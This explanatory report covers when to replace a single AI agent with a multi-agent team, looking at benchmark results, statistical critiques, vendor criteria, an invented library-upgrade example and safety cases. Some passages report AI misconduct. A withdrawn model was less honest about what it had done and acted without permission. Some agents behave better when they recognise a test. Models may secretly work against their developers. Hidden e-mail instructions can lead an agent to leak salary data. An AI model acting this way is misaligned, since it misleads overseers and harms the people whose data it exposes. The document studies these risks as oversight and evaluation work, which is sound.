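| Benchmark | Kind of task | One agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus | Web research | 31.8% | Peers, +9% | Independent, −35% |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line work | 34.4% | Independent, +2% | Orchestrator, −19% |
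| Finance-Agent | Financial analysis | 34.9% | Orchestrator, +81% | Independent, +57% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Software repair | 52.2% | Hybrid, −2% | Independent, −15% |
| PlanCraft | Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | Hybrid, −39% | Independent, −70% |
| WorkBench | Office tasks | 62.9% | Peers, +6% | Independent, −11% |

Every kind of team did much better than a single agent on financial analysis and much worse on sequential planning. No team did much better than a single agent on the other four benchmarks. Averaged over all benchmarks and layouts, teams scored 0.3% below single agents, but that average combines large gains and large losses.

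The results on the two newest benchmarks are the least certain, because each model attempted only 20 tasks with each layout. On SWE-bench Verified, an orchestrated team raised the score of GPT-5 nano, a small model, from 5% to 35%, but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 70% to 50%. On Terminal-Bench, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 45% to 10%, or from nine tasks to two. Most of these scores have a margin of error of about 20 points, so the results for individual models are mainly useful when combined.

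Even on tasks where a team helped, adding more agents didn't always improve results. When Kim and colleagues varied the team size from one to nine agents, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven. Orchestrated teams using the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro gained little from having more than five.

### Whether the budgets were equal

Kim and colleagues say they held prompts, tools and computing budgets constant, but the details they report don't fit this well. They give the same average for every arrangement, about 4,800 reasoning tokens per trial, yet also say that teams used 1.6 to 6.2 times the single agent's token budget. Single agents averaged 7.2 turns, orchestrated teams 27.7 and hybrids 44.3.

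The step limits differed as well. A single agent could take at most ten steps. In an orchestrated team, three workers could each take three steps per round for up to five rounds, or 45 steps in total, plus the orchestrator's own. A team of three peers could take 27. A budget not described in the appendix may have equalized resources, but judging by the published figures, teams generally had more.

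If the teams used more computation than the single agents, their losses are more convincing than their gains. A team that uses more computation and still does worse at planning has clearly not benefited from being a team. But the 81% gain in financial analysis may come partly from having more steps, and nobody reports what a single agent would have scored with 45 steps instead of ten. Under PACE's rule, this gain and the five gains in the audit that come from this study would be undetermined.

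Extra steps probably don't explain the whole financial result. Teams also had more steps on the planning tasks and lost badly, so the kind of work must matter too. Kim and colleagues give each benchmark a complexity score, but that score depends partly on how much teams struggled on it, so it can't independently explain why they struggled.

### The 45% threshold

Kim and colleagues get their figure of about 45%, the single-agent success rate above which extra agents supposedly stop helping, from an equation fitted to all 260 results. Leaving aside a small term for duplicated work, the effect of adding agents in that equation is proportional to

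0.040 − 0.236 × P

where P is the single agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations above or below the average. The effect is zero when P = 0.040 / 0.236, or about 0.17, which the researchers convert to a success rate of about 45%.

Neither 0.040 nor 0.236 is known precisely enough to support such an exact threshold. The 95% interval for 0.040 runs from −0.074 to 0.155. Even if 0.236 is exactly right, values within that interval shift the threshold by up to about half a standard deviation in either direction. Correcting for having only six benchmarks raises the p-value for 0.236 from 0.004 to 0.105, which is not significant.

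The researchers nevertheless call the threshold their most robust finding and cite a p-value of 0.004 after the correction. That value belongs to a different term in the equation, the single agent's success rate on its own. It shows that teams tend to score higher on tasks where single agents also score higher, because some tasks are easier for both, but it doesn't show that adding agents stops helping.

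The benchmarks also differ in task structure, and six are too few to separate its effect from that of a high single-agent score. Of the three on which single agents scored below 45%, only financial analysis, which splits easily into parts, shows a large gain. Of the three above 45%, only PlanCraft, where each step depends on the one before, shows a large loss. Among the other four, the best team's result ranges from −2% to +9%, and WorkBench, which has the highest single-agent score of all six, shows the second-largest gain.

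Some decline in relative gains is also unavoidable as the single agent's score rises, because scores cannot exceed 100%. An agent that scores 34.9% can improve by at most 187%, while one that scores 62.9% can improve by at most 59%. A gain as large as the one on Finance-Agent was therefore impossible on WorkBench.

The best evidence for some kind of threshold comes from the results for individual models. Kim and colleagues report that 94% of the cases on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench fit the 45% rule. The published scores give the same percentage if the best of the four teams represents teams in general, but picking the best of four noisy scores makes it easy for teams to beat a weak single agent. Comparing only orchestrated teams with single agents avoids this problem:

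| Single agent's score | Cases | Team better | Equal | Team worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 45% | 9 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| 45% or higher | 9 | 0 | 0 | 9 |

Some of this pattern is probably luck, which over 20 tasks can make a single agent look harder or easier to beat than it is. But luck alone seems unlikely to produce nine losses in nine cases. A strong single agent probably does leave less for a team to add, even if nothing special happens at 45%.

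Results from three newer models also fit the general idea. On BrowseComp-Plus, the best team raised Gemini 3 Pro from 36% to 50%, Gemini 3 Flash from 34% to 48%, and GPT-5.2 only from 45% to 48%. But the equation wrongly predicted that the hybrid layout would do best for all three models. The researchers report that it predicted the best layout correctly in 87% of other cases, which they had held out when fitting it.

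All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and their successors would presumably score above 45% on several of the benchmarks. Stronger models may still benefit from teams, because success rates also depend on the task. The same model could score above the threshold on supplier reports and far below it on a forensic audit. But in the customer-service study described earlier, teams did worse than single agents even in the two cases where the 45% rule predicted gains.

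### What the 17-fold error figure measures

In another widely quoted result, Kim and colleagues report that independent workers amplify errors 17.2 times, while an orchestrator limits this to 4.4 times. Single agents failed on between 37.1% and 68.2% of tasks in these benchmarks, so even a team that failed every task would fail at most 1 / 0.371, or about 2.7, times as often. The 17.2 figure therefore cannot mean that independent teams failed 17 times as often as single agents, though it is easy to read that way.

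The first version of the study invited this misreading by defining the measure as a ratio of failure probabilities. The latest version describes it as "trace-level", which means that it comes from an analysis of the text in the agents' transcripts and not from counting failed tasks. The average success rates published beside it give a much less dramatic result:

| Arrangement | Trace-level error ratio | Tasks failed | Ratio of failed tasks to one agent |
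|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 1.0 | 53.4% | 1.00 |
| Independent workers | 17.2 | 63.0% | 1.18 |
| Peers | 7.8 | 52.3% | 0.98 |
| Orchestrator with workers | 4.4 | 53.7% | 1.01 |
| Hybrid | 5.1 | 54.8% | 1.03 |

Independent workers fail on about 18% more tasks than a single agent, while the other teams fail about as often as a single agent. Peers have a higher error ratio than an orchestrated team but complete slightly more tasks. In the researchers' equation, the error ratio has no significant effect by itself once the other measures are included. Elsewhere they report that independent teams had only 4.6% more factual errors than single agents, and teams with some form of checking had about 23% fewer.

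The figures still support the modest claim that more mistakes get through when work goes unchecked, but they don't justify multiplying a single agent's failure rate by 17, or by 4.4, to predict a team's failure rate.

### When there is a real case for a team

If every agent sees the same information, they can't gain more information by talking to each other. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves this mathematically but adds that discussion might still help by giving a model more time to work on a problem, as separate attempts or longer reasoning would. Communication can offer more than extra time when agents hold different information, when an outside check can reject bad changes, or when the agents use models that make different mistakes.

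Agents that have different information must also share it to benefit from it. In a test called Hidden Profile, each of five agents saw four facts that favoured a wrong candidate and two of the six facts that favoured the right one. Debate found the right candidate 18.2% of the time. With a nearly equal token budget, a vote by agents that saw only their own facts found the right candidate 1.0% of the time. Debate therefore did much better than separate work, but worse than choosing one of the four candidates at random, which would have scored 25%.

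The agents mostly failed to pass on what they knew, and all of them mentioned all their private facts in only 6% of cases. Replacing their messages with text about unrelated questions raised the score to 24.8%, perhaps because the agents could no longer persuade each other of the wrong answer. One copy of the same model that saw all the facts scored 92.5% and used 777 tokens, while the debate used 23,604. Llama 3.1 8B is weak by current standards, and stronger models may share facts better. Even so, a single agent is the first thing to try if it is allowed to see all the information and can fit it in its context window.

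The accounts of twelve large suppliers may not fit in one agent's context window, and an agent that has to cut its history may forget what it read first. Separate workers can each read a few suppliers' accounts in full. The fair comparison is with a single agent that works through the suppliers in turn and keeps notes, because it can also read more than fits in its context at once. If each worker only fills in one row and a program combines the rows, PACE doesn't count this as communication, and any benefit comes from dividing the work.

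Parallel work also saves time. If four workers handle three suppliers each, they might finish in little more than a quarter of the time one agent needs, while using about as many tokens. The department could reasonably prefer the team even with no gain in accuracy, as long as it states that speed is the reason.

Web research combines several of these advantages, and the best-known success of an agent team is in this area. Anthropic reported in 2025 that a research team with Claude Opus 4 as orchestrator and Claude Sonnet 4 as workers beat a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on an internal evaluation. The comparison did not match token use. Kim and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that such systems use 15 times as many tokens, but that figure is relative to an ordinary chat. A single agent also uses several times as many tokens as a chat, so the team used more tokens than the single agent, but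 not 15 times as many.

Anthropic's own analysis of BrowseComp, a related web research benchmark, attributed 80% of the variation in performance to token use alone, so much of the 90.2% gain probably came from extra computation. Teams may still have an advantage, because a lone agent's context fills up with search results, which could prevent it from using that many tokens well. Giving the lone agent the same number of tokens, along with a way to clear its context and keep notes, would test this.

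Long coding projects are the most ambitious examples. In February 2026, Anthropic described how 16 Claude agents wrote a C compiler of about 100,000 lines that could build the Linux kernel. The work took nearly 2,000 sessions and cost about $20,000. The agents could check their code against extensive tests and an existing compiler, and outside checks like these make teamwork safer. The project shows that a team can finish a very large job, but Anthropic reported no run in which one agent had the same budget and tests.

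Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) reports that in smaller coding experiments, two models working together did worse than one alone. This is compatible with the compiler result, since a compiler has many parts that agents can build and test separately, and a smaller program may not. One agent working through the compiler's parts in turn might well have matched the team's code for the same $20,000, but it would probably have taken far longer.

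## Criteria and evidence for moving to a team

A company that has tested its agent still has to decide whether the results justify building a team. Most published advice on this decision comes from companies that sell models or software, and the criteria fall into four groups:

- Readiness: the agent is reliable on the part of the job it would get.
- Need: one agent falls short on the whole job.
- Benefit: a team does better than one agent at equal cost.
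- Containment: when something goes wrong, the damage stays within known limits.

OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* recommends getting the most out of a single agent first. Developers should consider splitting the work among several agents when the single agent fails to follow complicated instructions, or when it keeps choosing the wrong tools even after the developers have improved the tools' names and descriptions. According to the guide, overlap between tools matters more than their number. Some developers manage more than 15 distinct tools with one agent, while others struggle with fewer than 10 that overlap.

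Anthropic names three situations in which several agents consistently do better than one: when context pollution lowers performance, when work can run in parallel, and when agents can specialize in different tools or instructions. It considers 15 to 20 tools a warning sign that an agent may have too many. Before splitting the agent, developers should try a search tool that loads tool descriptions only when needed, which can cut token use by up to 85%.

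The decision tree in Microsoft's Cloud Adoption Framework, its guidance for cloud customers, assigns jobs that cross a security or compliance boundary directly to several agents. Other jobs normally start with a single-agent test.

Two other proposals concern how far to trust an agent, whether or not it joins a team. Rabanser and colleagues propose that an agent meet minimum levels of consistency and safety before it is promoted. GitLab's *How to design a decision-grade pilot for agentic AI*, from November 2026, is a framework for deciding whether an agent may take over a particular workflow. GitLab sells software-development tools, including agents, so it has a commercial interest in pilots that lead to wider use.

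| Group | Who proposes it | What developers measure | Number given | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readiness | Rabanser and colleagues | Consistency and safety | No pass mark | Tests of 15 models, but not of any minimum |
| Readiness | GitLab (vendor) | Share of results that reviewers accept, by type of task | Developers choose; 70% and 85% in an example | An invented example |
| Need | OpenAI (vendor) | Failures to follow instructions or choose the right tool | No failure rate; 10 and 15 tools as illustrations | Experience with customers |
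| Need | Anthropic (vendor) | Full contexts, parallel subtasks, number of tools | 15 to 20 tools or more | In-house tests and experience with customers |
| Need | Microsoft (vendor) | Result of a single-agent test | No pass mark | Vendor's advice |
| Need | Kim and colleagues | Single agent's success rate | About 45% | Six benchmarks; the exact figure is unreliable |
| Benefit | Sajjadi Mohammadabadi | Team's lead over a baseline with at least equal resources | No minimum lead | Audit of nine studies |
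| Benefit | Anthropic (vendor) | Whether the gain justifies the extra cost | Teams use 3 to 10 times the tokens; no minimum gain | In-house tests |
| Containment | GitLab (vendor) | Actions out of scope, bypassed approvals, untraceable changes | Zero | An invented example |
| Containment | Reid and colleagues | Unexpected results at each stage of testing | None | Risk analysis, without a trial |

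### Where the numbers are missing

There is no general threshold for how reliable an agent must be before it joins a team, or for how much a team must outperform a single agent to justify using it. The proposals describe what to measure and compare, but leave developers to set both thresholds.

More numbers are available for need than for the other criteria, but tool counts are only a rough guide to it. An agent that always picks the right tool from a set of 25 doesn't need a team. If an agent has eight tools and keeps confusing two of them, it may only need better tool descriptions.

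Zero is a clear threshold for containment, but no test can prove that a violation will never happen. GitLab's example illustrates this well. A team wants an agent to diagnose failed software pipelines and prepare fixes for a developer's approval. It collects 30 past failures of three types and runs the agent three times on each. Before starting, it sets a minimum acceptance rate for each type:

| Type of failure | Accepted fixes | Threshold | Verdict |
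|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration errors | 27 of 30 (90%) | 85% | Pass |
| Flaky tests, which fail only some of the time | 22 of 30 (73%) | 70% | Pass |
| Permission problems | 15 of 30 (50%) | 85% | Fail |

The agent breaks no rules in the 90 runs, and it refuses or escalates all ten requests designed to tempt it to exceed its limits. The median human effort per failure drops from 40 minutes to 29. The team lets the agent prepare fixes for configuration errors and flaky tests, but only recommend fixes for permission problems. The agent is not allowed to carry out any changes itself.

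Separating the types was essential here because the pooled acceptance rate of 71% would have met a single 70% threshold, even though half the fixes for permission problems were wrong or unusable.

The two passes are less certain than they look, though. With 27 successes in 30 runs, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is 73% to 98%, so the agent's true rate may well be below 85%. For flaky tests, the interval is 54% to 88%. Even these ranges are too narrow if the agent tends to repeat its result on the same failure, because each row covers only ten different failures. GitLab calculates that 90 runs without a violation support a true violation rate below about 3%, but if the three runs on each failure always had the same result, they would support only a rate below about 10%.

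### Setting a threshold from the cost of failure

A threshold makes sense only in relation to what a failure costs. If an agent saves S dollars on each job and each failure costs L dollars, the company breaks even when the agent's reliability is

R = 1 − S / L

If every stage of a job has to succeed and failures are independent, each of n stages needs a reliability of R^(1/n) for the whole job to have a reliability of R. The table assumes a saving of $200 per job and five stages. The last column shows how many runs without a failure would support the reliability required of one stage at 95% confidence.

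| Cost of a failure | Whole job | Each stage | Runs per stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| $400 | 50% | 87.1% | 22 |
| $2,000 | 90% | 97.9% | 143 |
| $20,000 | 99% | 99.8% | 1,491 |

An agent that is reliable enough for one company could therefore lose money for another. Adding stages also raises the reliability required, so a pass mark for a single agent can't simply carry over to an agent in a team.

Better containment can lower the reliability a company needs. Suppose a failure costs $2,000 if nobody notices it but $400 if the agent reports it. If the agent reports half of its failures, the average failure costs $1,200, which lowers the break-even reliability from 90% to 83%.

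Averages are a poor criterion for disasters that a company could not survive or that would injure people. Some industries set explicit limits for these. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Demonstrating that rate by testing alone would take about three billion hours without such an error. A company can't test an aircraft or an agent for that long, so it has to keep agents from taking the most dangerous actions.

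### One decision from start to finish

Suppose the company with the broken invoicing program handles about 1,000 library upgrades a year across all its software. Each upgrade has five stages: find out why the build fails, repair it, add tests for any changed behavior, update the user guide, and prepare the release. The company expects an agent to save $200 per upgrade and a failure to cost $2,000, so it wants evidence that at least 90% of upgrades succeed without intervention. All these figures are invented.

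According to the table above, each stage needs 143 runs without a failure. Testing all five stages this way would take 715 runs, and a good system would probably fail. An agent that is 99% reliable at one stage has only a 24% chance of completing 143 runs without a failure. If all five stages were that reliable, 95% of upgrades would succeed, but the system would have less than a one in a thousand chance of passing all five tests.

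The company therefore uses the 143-run test only for the repair, where a mistake could put errors into customers' invoices. It gives the other stages shorter tests to find weak spots, and relies on runs of the whole job to support the 90% claim. Before the first run, it writes down these rules:

| Question | Test | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Need | One agent does the whole job on 50 past upgrades | If 45 or more succeed, plan no team | 31 succeed |
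| Readiness: repair | The agent repairs 143 different broken builds | No failures | No failures |
| Readiness: other stages | The agent does each stage 30 times, starting from correct inputs | At most two failures per stage | 0, 1, 1 and 2 failures |
| Benefit | One agent and a two-agent team do the same 60 new upgrades, with $40 of model use per upgrade | The 95% interval for the team's lead lies entirely above 5 points | 40 succeed against 54 |
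| Containment | The team receives 20 requests for forbidden actions | It refuses or escalates all of them | All refused or escalated |
| Confirmation | The final team does 103 new upgrades | At most five failures and no forbidden action | Four failures, no forbidden action |

The test of need comes first because it is the quickest way to find out that no team is necessary. The company builds the first version of an agent with the most capable model available, as OpenAI advises. If the company started with a weaker model, it might build a team to solve a problem that a better model could have solved.

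The single agent completes 62% of the upgrades. Thirteen of its 19 failures occur in the user guide or release stage, after its context has filled up with error messages and test output. It does both stages well when it starts with a clean context and a correct list of changes, so the long history probably causes these failures.

The company must then decide where to divide the work. Anthropic recommends splitting a job by the information each part needs, not by the type of work. In one of its experiments, a team with a planner, implementer, tester and reviewer spent more tokens on coordination than on the work itself. The company therefore has one agent diagnose the problem, repair the build and add tests, because all three tasks require detailed knowledge of the code. A second agent updates the guide and prepares the release. This leaves one handoff instead of the four that five agents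 would need.

To make the comparison fair, the company also improves the single agent by letting it keep notes and clear its context between stages. On the 60 new upgrades, both the team and the single agent succeed on 37, only the team on 17, only the single agent on three, and neither on three. The team's success rate is 23 percentage points higher, with a 95% interval of about 10 to 37 points. The company had required a lead of more than five points because five points are worth $100 per upgrade, which is more than the upkeep it expects a second agent to add.

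The team's 54 successes in 60 are not enough to support the 90% claim, because the 95% interval for its true success rate is 79% to 96%. Four of its six failures happened because the first agent's summary left out a change that the user guide should have mentioned. The company replaces the free-form summary with a list of required items and tests the new version on upgrades that neither agent has worked on.

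Passing a test of 46 upgrades with at most one failure would support the 90% claim, but a team that is 96% reliable would pass only 45% of the time. If the test had 103 upgrades and allowed up to five failures, the same team would pass 77% of the time. The company chooses the longer test, and the team passes with four failures.

Even so, 103 upgrades without a forbidden action are evidence only that the violation rate is about 3% or less. To limit the damage in this kind of work, GitLab sensibly suggests having the agent prepare a release script and letting ordinary software run it. The company does this and gives neither agent permission to publish anything.

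### When to stop or go back

The company also has to decide what to do if the agent fails one of the 143 repairs. It can fix the cause and start again with new builds, but only once. An agent that is exactly 97.9% reliable has about a 5% chance of passing each time, so a company that keeps trying will eventually approve one that isn't good enough.

Mondaq's *Contracting For Effective Agentic AI Pilots*, a legal guide for companies that buy agents, recommends putting such rules in the contract. The contract should distinguish failures that the supplier may fix and retest from those that pause or end the pilot. In the upgrade example, the supplier could be allowed to fix a missing paragraph in the user guide and retest, while a deleted test could pause or end the pilot.

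After launch, an engineer checks 20 randomly chosen upgrades each month. If three or more have failed, the team goes back to working under approval. A team with a steady 4% failure rate would trigger this rule in about 4% of months, or roughly once every two years. If the failure rate rose to 20%, the team would have a 79% chance of triggering it in any given month. A single forbidden action stops the team immediately.

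OpenAI went back a stage with a model trained for long tasks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the model, in limited internal use, failed in ways that earlier tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from those failures and added monitoring of the model's whole sequence of actions before restoring limited access. A company that goes back a stage should also build new tests from the failures it finds, because repeating the tests that missed the problem would probably produce another pass.

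### When one agent is enough

If the single agent had completed 47 of the first 50 upgrades, the company would, under its rule, have stopped planning for a team and given the agent the 143 repairs and the 103 new upgrades to do alone. If the agent had then passed the repair test and completed 98 of the 103 upgrades, it would have met the target.

A perfect team could then raise the success rate on upgrades by at most 4.9 percentage points, which is less than the five-point lead the company requires. The company should keep one agent, even if its transcripts look messy and a diagram of specialized agents would look more impressive. The remaining failures may still be worth fixing, but the company can start with the agent's instructions and tools.

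Staying with a single agent can also be the right choice when that agent falls short. If the single agent had completed 40 of the 60 upgrades and the team 42, the company would have needed something better than the single agent, but the team would have been hardly any better. Neither system would be ready to work unsupervised, so an engineer would have to review the results, and reviewing one transcript is easier than reviewing two.

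### Objections to testing in stages

**Testing may cost too much for a small number of upgrades.** If every run used its full budget, the tests above would cost $13,550 in model use. Preparing the upgrades and the scoring code might take another $25,000 of engineers' time. At the success rate in the final test, the team saves about $122 per upgrade after accounting for failures, so recovering the cost of testing would take about 315 upgrades. That is less than four months at 1,000 upgrades a year, but almost eight years at 40 a year.

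The objection is correct for the smaller company, which would do better to keep one agent and have an engineer check every result. GitLab describes four levels of authority: an agent can recommend an action, prepare it, carry it out with approval, or act alone within set limits. The smaller company could stop at the second level, which would require much less evidence.

**The results expire when the model changes.** New models arrive so often that a long series of tests may be out of date soon after it ends. The company can keep using the tested version while it tests the new one, provided the supplier still offers it. It can reuse the upgrades and scoring code, so repeating the final test would cost at most $4,120 in model use. It needs to add some new upgrades each time, or it may gradually tune its agents to the old ones.

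Skipping the retest because the new model is better overall would be risky. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, relays an interview in which OpenAI's head of safety systems explained why the company scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. Either change could undermine a team whose members rely on one another's reports.

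The company should retest the single agent as well as the team, because a better model may make the team unnecessary. Anthropic says that techniques for compressing an agent's history are already easing context limits, and that stronger orchestrators increasingly don't need a separate agent to check their workers' results. In the upgrade example, the team does better only because the single agent's context fills up. If a new model can handle the longer history, the company can go back to one agent.

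**Security may require separate agents even when a single agent scores well.** Microsoft's decision tree rightly makes this exception. Suppose a job involves both handling salary records and reading e-mails from strangers. An agent that does both has the salaries in its context when it reads an e-mail that may contain hidden instructions to send them somewhere. A high success rate on ordinary jobs doesn't remove that risk.

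The company can then skip the tests of need and benefit, because a single agent isn't an option. It still needs to test whether each agent can do its part and whether failures stay bounded. Containment becomes more important, since using two agents provides no protection if the one that reads e-mails can get the salaries by asking the other. The separation has to hold in both the access controls and the messages between the agents.

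Sometimes one agent with narrower permissions is enough. If the requirement is only that nobody publishes a release without approval, the company can put an approval step in front of the publishing tool. Separate agents are necessary when two sets of information must not appear in the same context, or when one agent must not hold two particular sets of permissions.

### Safety cases as a way to argue from evidence

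The company now has six test results, but it still has to explain why passing those tests justifies moving to a team. Other industries use safety cases for this. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers of the most capable AI models should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough, and proposes safety cases as one way to do so.

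In September 2026, two months after its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI proposed something similar for training. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" and says matching the rigor of aviation or nuclear power will be hard.

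The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the proposal applies only to reinforcement learning, not to deployment inside or outside the company, so it does not cover teams of agents in ordinary use. A company testing a team could still use several of its recommendations, such as storing transcripts where nobody can alter them and having a monitor that pauses a run before it does harm. OpenAI also recommends tracking whether models recognize that they are being tested. An agent that behaves better when it recognizes a test could pass every readiness test and still be unreliable at work.

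The form of the argument is also useful. A safety case links each claim to its evidence, and the writer can add what might still be wrong. For the two-agent upgrade team, the main claim is that it may prepare releases without supervision. The supporting claims could look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The repair is reliable | 143 different builds repaired without a failure | Next year's libraries may cause new kinds of fault |
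| One agent is not enough | 40 of 60 upgrades, with notes and a way to clear its context | A newer model may do better |
| The team is better at equal cost | 54 of the same 60 upgrades, with the same budget | There may be a better way to spend $40 on one agent |
| The whole job succeeds often enough | 99 of 103 new upgrades | The past upgrades may be easier than future ones |
| Failures stay bounded | No forbidden action in 103 upgrades, and no permission to publish | The permissions may have a gap |

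The last column shows when the company should reopen the decision. For example, a new model is a reason to doubt the second claim, and a change in the access system is a reason to doubt the fifth.

OpenAI has since extended the idea beyond training. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) lists safety cases among the company's new processes and says that a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before outside release. During research, OpenAI relies heavily on isolation and monitoring because it is less certain how the model will behave. As the model gains access, its own good behavior and the controls around it become more important. A company could introduce a team of agents in the same way, starting in a sealed copy of its systems and granting access as the evidence grows.

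A safety case can also persuade people of something false, because the people who write it usually want approval. Outside reviewers are one protection. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including Apollo Research, whose work is meant to complement OpenAI's safety cases. According to Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo will examine four claims about whether models could secretly work against their developers:

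- Training did not reward such behavior.
- Demanding tests don't bring it out.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

The claims compensate for one another's weaknesses. Models could have a clean record in tests and internal use because they behave well or because they hide bad behavior, and the fourth claim is about distinguishing the two. Apollo can publish unfavorable findings, although OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but objects that they have less than the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

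The company with the upgrade team could ask an engineer from another department to do a smaller version of this work. The engineer would need the full transcripts, permission to run new tests, and no stake in whether the company deploys the team.
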